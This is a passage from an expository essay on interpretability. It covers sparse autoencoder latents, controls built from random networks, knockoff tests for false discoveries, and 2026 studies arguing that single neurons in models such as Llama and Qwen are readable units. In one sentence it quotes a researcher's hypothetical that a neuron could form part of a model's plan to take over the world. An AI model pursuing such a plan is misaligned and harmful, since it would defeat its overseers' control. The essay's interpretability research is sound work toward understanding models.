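The second interpretation is a problem even for SAEs trained on real models, as with the hypothetical latent for Wikipedia's citation style. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe patterns in a set of activations, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. The two can differ because activations are transformed data, and data contain far more patterns than a network of limited size can learn to use.

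In one of the post's examples, a small network learns to calculate x² with ten neurons. The output depends on only one direction in activation space, the one given by the output weights. The other nine dimensions contain by-products of the calculation. Nothing in SAE training favors the direction that matters, so an SAE trained on these activations may return many others that vary systematically with x. A researcher can read the right direction off the output weights in a network this small, but this is much harder in a large layer that performs thousands of such calculations with overlapping neurons. There, the by-products could look like meaningful features.

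A commenter on the post pointed out another way to find the direction in the small network, which is to calculate how the output changes with each neuron's activation. These gradients all point along the direction. This supports Apollo Research's own proposal to look for features using weights, gradients or several layers together. Another commenter accepted the examples but not the title, arguing that a layer's activations are still a good place to start because they contain everything needed for the model's prediction.

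Features of the data can still be useful, as in the study of news headlines. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* treats latents as tags for properties of a text. It uses them to compare collections of text, and finds that the chatbot Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models.

### Tests that separate trained from random networks

Studies in which other tests did find a difference support the third interpretation, that the tests are too weak. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on networks that had learned to predict moves in chess and Othello. The networks received only lists of moves, not board positions. The chess network predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it must track where the pieces are, and linear probes can recover almost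 the whole board from its activations.

The researchers therefore knew which properties to look for, such as "there is a knight on f3". Their first measure, coverage, finds the latent that best detects each property and averages the F1 scores of these latents. The second, board reconstruction, selects latents that indicate a property correctly at least 95% of the time in 1,000 games, then uses them to reconstruct the positions in 1,000 other games.

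| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Board reconstruction separates the trained networks from the random ones very clearly. Coverage separates them less well, partly because a latent can score above zero without detecting anything. If a property holds in a share p of positions, a latent that is always active has an F1 score of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.18 when p is 10%.

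Heap and colleagues reply that board games differ from language. A concept such as "serendipitous" is rare in text, but a useful chess concept may not be rare in games, so sparsity need not indicate meaning there. The choice of test probably matters at least as much. Karvonen and colleagues tested for properties that a network has to work out from a whole sequence of moves, whereas an auto-interpretability score can be high for any pattern that is easy to describe. Many of their latents from trained networks responded only to certain tokens, and those would probably have received high auto-interpretability scores.

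A random network may also be too easy to beat as a control. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that board reconstruction reached 0.52 in the first layer of the trained chess network, where probes find little information about the board, when pieces still on their starting squares were counted. Early in a game, the positions of most pieces are easy to guess. The 0.85 in a later layer is still a clear improvement, but it is less impressive next to 0.52 than next to 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends choosing among several blank controls for this reason. Researchers can randomise one block of a network or use a partly trained copy, and each choice tests a different explanation of where a result comes from. For language models, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no control comparable to leaving out the starting squares.

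The connections between latents can also help separate trained from random networks. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE on the input of a block of neurons and another on its output. They calculated how much a small change in each active input latent changes each active output latent. With 32 active latents in each SAE, this gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers per token. Fewer of these numbers were large in a trained Pythia model than in a random one, so each output latent in the trained model depended mainly on a few input latents. The difference was small for ordinary SAEs and much larger when the researchers also trained the SAEs to keep the connections sparse.

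Three of the four researchers had worked on the study of random networks, so they knew that label scores could miss the difference. Their new SAEs had about the same label scores as ordinary ones but revealed more of the structure that training had produced. Farnik and colleagues call the comparison preliminary, and it covers one block at a time. It shows that training makes the connections sparser on average, but it doesn't identify which latents correspond to variables the network uses.

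### Knockoffs and false discoveries

Even with a test that distinguishes whole networks, researchers still have to choose individual latents. If a researcher tests 10,000 latents for a link with sentiment and none has one, about 500 will still pass at the usual 5% significance level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives each latent its own blank control.

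A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's values. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals have, but the computer generates them without looking at the sentiment labels. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together and learns to predict sentiment. Each latent gets the score

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

where β_j is the weight that the classifier puts on the latent and β̃_j the weight it puts on the copy. If the latent adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer either, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck. The method selects all latents with a score of at least t, where t is the smallest value for which

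(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the share of false discoveries that the researcher is willing to accept.

Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active latents in one layer of the smallest Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews and a q of 10%. The method selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents can have had equally strong negative scores, because (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3%, and a twelfth would raise the ratio to 10.1%, above the 10% limit.

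Some of the paper's conclusions go beyond what the guarantee supports. The guarantee limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so more than a tenth of these 129 could be false. It doesn't limit how many real links the method missed. Enkhbayar describes the unselected 75% of latents as noise or spurious correlations, but some may have had a real link that was too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences. Enkhbayar also treats the latents with the most negative scores as misleading, although the method assumes that chance alone will produce scores like these.

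The guarantee also depends on how closely the copies resemble the originals. Enkhbayar generated the copies from a normal distribution, but a typical SAE latent is often exactly zero and never negative. Copies that lack these properties may not be a fair comparison, so the true share of false discoveries could be higher than 10%.

With better copies, the method would show that a latent carries information about sentiment that the other latents in the test don't. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this doesn't show the latent causes anything the model does. It also doesn't show that the model learned the latent. Reviews that contain the word "terrible" tend to be negative, so a latent for that token could pass the test in a random network as easily as in a trained one. Knockoffs guard against chance findings, which were the problem in the dead salmon study, but the results of Heap and colleagues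 have a different cause. Ruling that out too would require running the same selection on an untrained copy of the model, which Enkhbayar did not do.

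## Single neurons as rival units

Researchers turned to dictionaries because they had given up on reading a network's own neurons. But a neuron has a clear advantage over a latent because it can be defined without training a dictionary, so its value on a given input is part of the exact record. If neurons had clear meanings, saying that a model is representing the Golden Gate Bridge would involve only two claims, one about a recorded value and one about its label, without having to infer a direction.

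In 2026, researchers at the company Goodfire, the research lab Transluce and Anthropic each argued that neurons are much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. The best-known case is a neuron that people have interpreted in two ways.

### From cats and cars to a V shape

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. The 2020 article *Zoom In*, by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described its neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e) as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", as quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. It became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Researchers considered whether cats and cars might have something in common. The explainer *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the example of "sleekness". If the neuron responded to sleekness, images made to activate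 it should include snakes and ferrets, but according to the explainer, experiments of this kind produced only cats and cars.

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, returned to the same grid of images in an essay of 15 October 2026 and asked what single thing it might show. In a passage quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the essay, Cammarata says it was almost immediately obvious that the neuron detects a V shape. A cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

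The neuron's weights and its values on those images were the same in 2020 and 2026. Only the interpretation changed, much as Hanson's two biologists saw different things on one slide. Observation can therefore be theory-laden even without a dictionary or a sparsity rule. In 2020 the researchers described neurons with nouns, and the superposition hypothesis gave them a reason not to expect the nouns to be related. Cammarata now recommends asking how one would describe a neuron without using a group of nouns.

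If a pool table activates 4e:55, the earlier conclusion that only cats and cars do so was wrong, probably because the experiments covered too narrow a range of images. But the new reading needs testing too. With enough effort, people can find something in common between almost any two objects, so a theme that fits the old examples is weak evidence for it. The bullet train and the dobermann are better evidence, especially if Cammarata predicted the neuron's response before measuring it.

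Head Topics reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. The passage Mowshowitz quotes makes a stronger claim, that 4e:55 is not a cat and car neuron at all. An experiment could distinguish the two claims by comparing the neuron's responses to a pool table and an equally pointed cat. If the responses are equally strong, "V shape" fully describes what activates the neuron. If the response to the cat is stronger, the label leaves something out. Later layers also matter, because they might use the neuron mainly as evidence that the picture contains a car.

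A neuron can also look muddled because the observer lacks the right concept. A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines people who know about temperature but have never heard of entropy. They would think that a quantity that rises both when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix had two unrelated meanings. Cammarata found something similar in a large language model, where one neuron responded to "pr", some base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and the translated Bengali fitted the same pattern.

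*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons for later neurons to read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads this combination. This objection is more serious than a new label, because a stored combination doesn't count as one of the network's variables if nothing in the network uses it.

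### Counting neurons with one job

A neuron in Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, can take positive or negative values, and a "neuron pole" is one end of that range. From preliminary audits, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. The 90% is a share of poles, so it doesn't measure how many neurons have a single meaning. If every neuron used both ends and the two were independent, 81% of neurons (0.9²) would have one main job at each end, and many of those would still have two jobs altogether.

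There was no fixed rule for what counts as one job. Cammarata says in a footnote that the share of neurons that pass depends on how far one looks into a neuron's weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages do. More neurons pass if the rater accepts looser connections. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, and its weaker activations include stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Cammarata treats these as offshoots of one job and calls the pattern recursive generalisation. In another case, a neuron that detected "iy" early in training came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all.

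The result measures something different from OpenAI's 2023 labelling project, which Cammarata started and which found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. As *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains, the older figure counts the neurons in GPT-2 for which GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activity. There were 5,203 of these among some 307,000. A neuron with one main job can still fail this test if its label poorly predicts how strongly it responds. Mowshowitz also warns that the apparent improvement from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like.

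A fairer comparison uses the same network. Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, using modern AI tools, now judges that about 70% of a random 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference from 1.7%. GPT-2 XL hasn't changed, so the difference must come from the tools and the standard that the neurons have to meet, though it's unclear how much comes from each.

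Some of the improvement in newer models may be real, however. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that later designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but Cammarata judged that 99 to 100% were in the new version. If so, the training set-up would explain some of the difficulty people had interpreting neurons in older networks, and conclusions about neurons in one network may not apply to another.

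Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Nanda also objects that even if every neuron had one meaning, knowing what each one detects does not guarantee a complete picture of the network. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

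### Tests that rely less on taste

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), replaces "one job" with a more technical criterion. For each neuron in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drive it and how later parts use its output. They grouped these connection patterns into "modes" and found that most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the others. They also found exceptions, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes, and accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

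The paper also gives some justification for concentrating on strong activations. Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero among the neurons in the model's specialised blocks, and the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. This partly answers a possible objection to Cammarata, which is that he has gone back to the top examples Bricken and colleagues avoided, and that these can make a neuron look easier to interpret than it is. But a 2.9% rise is not negligible, and a rare use of a neuron could matter a great deal on a few texts while hardly changing the average.

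They then tested written descriptions of the neurons in three ways. Given a neuron's description, a language model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easy. When they removed a neuron and put back values predicted from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair, in the range where the neuron is strongly active. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because a description that merely summarised known examples would give little help in exceeding them.

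testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replied that all such results depend on which texts the researchers used. A safety researcher most needs an explanation to hold on unfamiliar inputs. The reply suggests trying gibberish, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and prompts containing an invented pattern that the model has to learn on the spot. This is the same difficulty that arises in labelling latents, since a neuron's definition may be exact while the evidence for its label still comes from a sample.

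### Why a neuron is a natural unit

A neuron is one axis of a space, and in the first section it was only one of infinitely many directions. The reason to treat it as special lies in how the network computes. In a simplified form, a block of neurons (usually called an MLP) takes the residual stream r and calculates

h = σ(W_in r)

m = W_out h

The list h holds the neurons' activations, and the block adds m to the residual stream. The nonlinear function σ acts on each entry of h separately, so what the block computes depends on the choice of axes. For example, if σ sets negative numbers to zero and the neurons receive (1, −1), the result is (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same input becomes (1.41, 0), which σ leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

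Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a basis in which the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes. A network can still spread a variable over many neurons. But the network's own arithmetic determines these axes, whereas an SAE's directions depend on settings a researcher chose.

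The block's output m has no privileged basis, and neither does the residual stream. Take any rotation R. Replace every matrix W that writes to the stream with RW, and every matrix W that reads from it with WRᵀ. A layer that used to receive Wr now receives

(WRᵀ)(Rr) = Wr

so the network gives exactly the same output, although every number in the stream may have changed. (The normalisation steps in models such as Llama don't spoil the argument, because they depend only on the stream's length once we move their fixed scale factors into the next matrix.) A single entry of the residual stream therefore has no better claim to a meaning than any other direction.

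Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, there could still be superposition in the residual stream, where neurons add their outputs. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a stream of only 4,096 dimensions. That makes 112 vectors per dimension, so many of them have to overlap. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge comes from the residual stream in the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, where there are no neurons to read instead.

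### Tracing a circuit through neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many units it takes to account for a particular behaviour, and whether it takes more neurons than SAE latents. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "does" to "do", and after "The athletes that the managers like" it should prefer "do". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the units that matter and 40 new pairs to test them.

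A circuit here is a set of units C that the researchers leave alone while they fix all the others at their average values. If m(C) is the model's remaining preference for the right verb, m(M) its normal preference and m(∅) its preference with every unit at its average, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The faithfulness is 0.95 if the normal preference is 4, fixing every unit at its average reduces it to 0, and the circuit alone gives 3.8. To measure a second score, completeness, the researchers instead fix the circuit's units at their averages and leave the rest alone. A score near zero is good here because it means the circuit leaves out little.

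They choose the units by multiplying how much a neuron's value changes between the singular and plural sentences by how much that value affects the preference. They calculate this effect using a technique called RelP, in a version of the network whose nonlinear steps are frozen for that one sentence. RelP takes one backward pass, while the more common method, integrated gradients, took ten in their set-up. They ran all the final tests on the original network.

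With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was almost perfectly faithful and complete, and on the order of 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour. Neuron circuits needed no more units than circuits of latents from a public collection of SAEs, even though Arora and colleagues let the SAE circuits include an error term for whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. Results for two Gemma models were broadly similar.

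Earlier studies had found neurons much worse, partly because they treated the entries of the block's output m, which has no privileged basis, as neurons. Using the activations h instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The rest of the gap closed only when the researchers replaced integrated gradients with RelP, so comparisons of units also depend on the methods used to find them. A sparse circuit shows that a few neurons have most of the effect, but not that those neurons are easy to interpret.

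To see whether the neurons made sense, the researchers used 50 questions about state capitals, such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic had studied this question in one of its own models with cross-layer transcoders and found Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the automatic method found 257 neurons with a noticeable effect on the answer about Dallas. The researchers read machine-written descriptions of these neurons, picked out 23 and sorted them into six groups, the same six Anthropic had found: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

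They then multiplied the values in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name other states' capitals, consistent with its label. Changing any of the six groups except "state" altered the top answer. Scaling just one neuron in the "say a capital" group between zero and twice its normal value changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. These changes are much smaller than the tenfold clamping that made Claude claim to be a bridge, so they are better evidence about what the neuron normally does.

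The six groups partly reflect the researchers' choices. They knew Anthropic's categories when they chose 23 neurons out of 257, and some neurons' descriptions fit their group only loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds mainly to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that they need a principled way to group the neurons.

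### What a neuron adds

A neuron's label usually describes the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap also looked at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. They tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neuron 2760 in layer 28 is active in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both, it makes "John" more likely as the next word. Its automatic description, which is based on when it is active, doesn't mention "John".

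In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not contradict the older finding that neurons respond to unrelated texts, because that finding concerns a neuron's inputs and this one concerns its output. Someone who reads the inputs to the "John" neuron would call it polysemantic, while someone who reads its output would not, and both would be reading the numbers correctly. But saying that the neuron adds the word "John" is a claim about a word, and it would be a mistake to infer that the neuron represents the evangelist.

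Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a researcher doesn't need a new translation for every layer. Facts were distributed, and the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap describe facts as spread out but still readable. This partly answers Nanda's worry about combinations, at least for simple facts, but we can infer less from it about a plan that a model has never carried out.

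A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests neurons on practical tasks. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods. In the *AxBench* comparison, SAEs were also worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts, so detection alone is not a reason to prefer neurons. Their practical advantage is that they can be used without training a dictionary or labelling examples.

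### Rivals or a second instrument

These results weaken one argument for SAEs, that researchers have no other readable units, and raise the standard for new dictionaries. Arora and colleagues point out that the study behind Anthropic's attribution graphs compared transcoders only with neurons selected by how active they were, not by their effect on the answer. The study therefore left open how much transcoders improve on the network's own units. Arora and colleagues want researchers to compare every new dictionary method with neurons selected by their effect on the answer.

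In deciding whether feature extraction counts as observation, neurons may be more useful as a check on SAEs than as a replacement for them. Unlike the latents of a second SAE trained with a new seed, neurons aren't shaped by squared reconstruction error or a sparsity penalty. So if a latent and a neuron have the same effect on the same prompts, faults of SAE training such as absorption and hedging can't explain the agreement.

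Neurons and SAEs are still not fully independent instruments. Language models label both neurons and latents by reading selected texts. Label scores for latents failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones, and label scores for neurons may be no more reliable. RelP and Anthropic's attribution graphs both freeze parts of the network when they calculate effects. The agreement about Texas is between two different language models, which suggests that both take the intermediate step but doesn't confirm any particular latent.

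Disagreement would be harder to interpret. A latent with no matching neuron might be an artefact of training, or it might be a real variable that the network spreads over many neurons, as it seems to do with facts. Within one model, researchers could compare the latents' directions in the residual stream with the fixed vectors that neurons add to it, though the match would be incomplete because attention and the token embeddings also add to the stream. They could also trace the same prompts with both kinds of unit and have someone who doesn't know the transcoder's categories sort the neurons.
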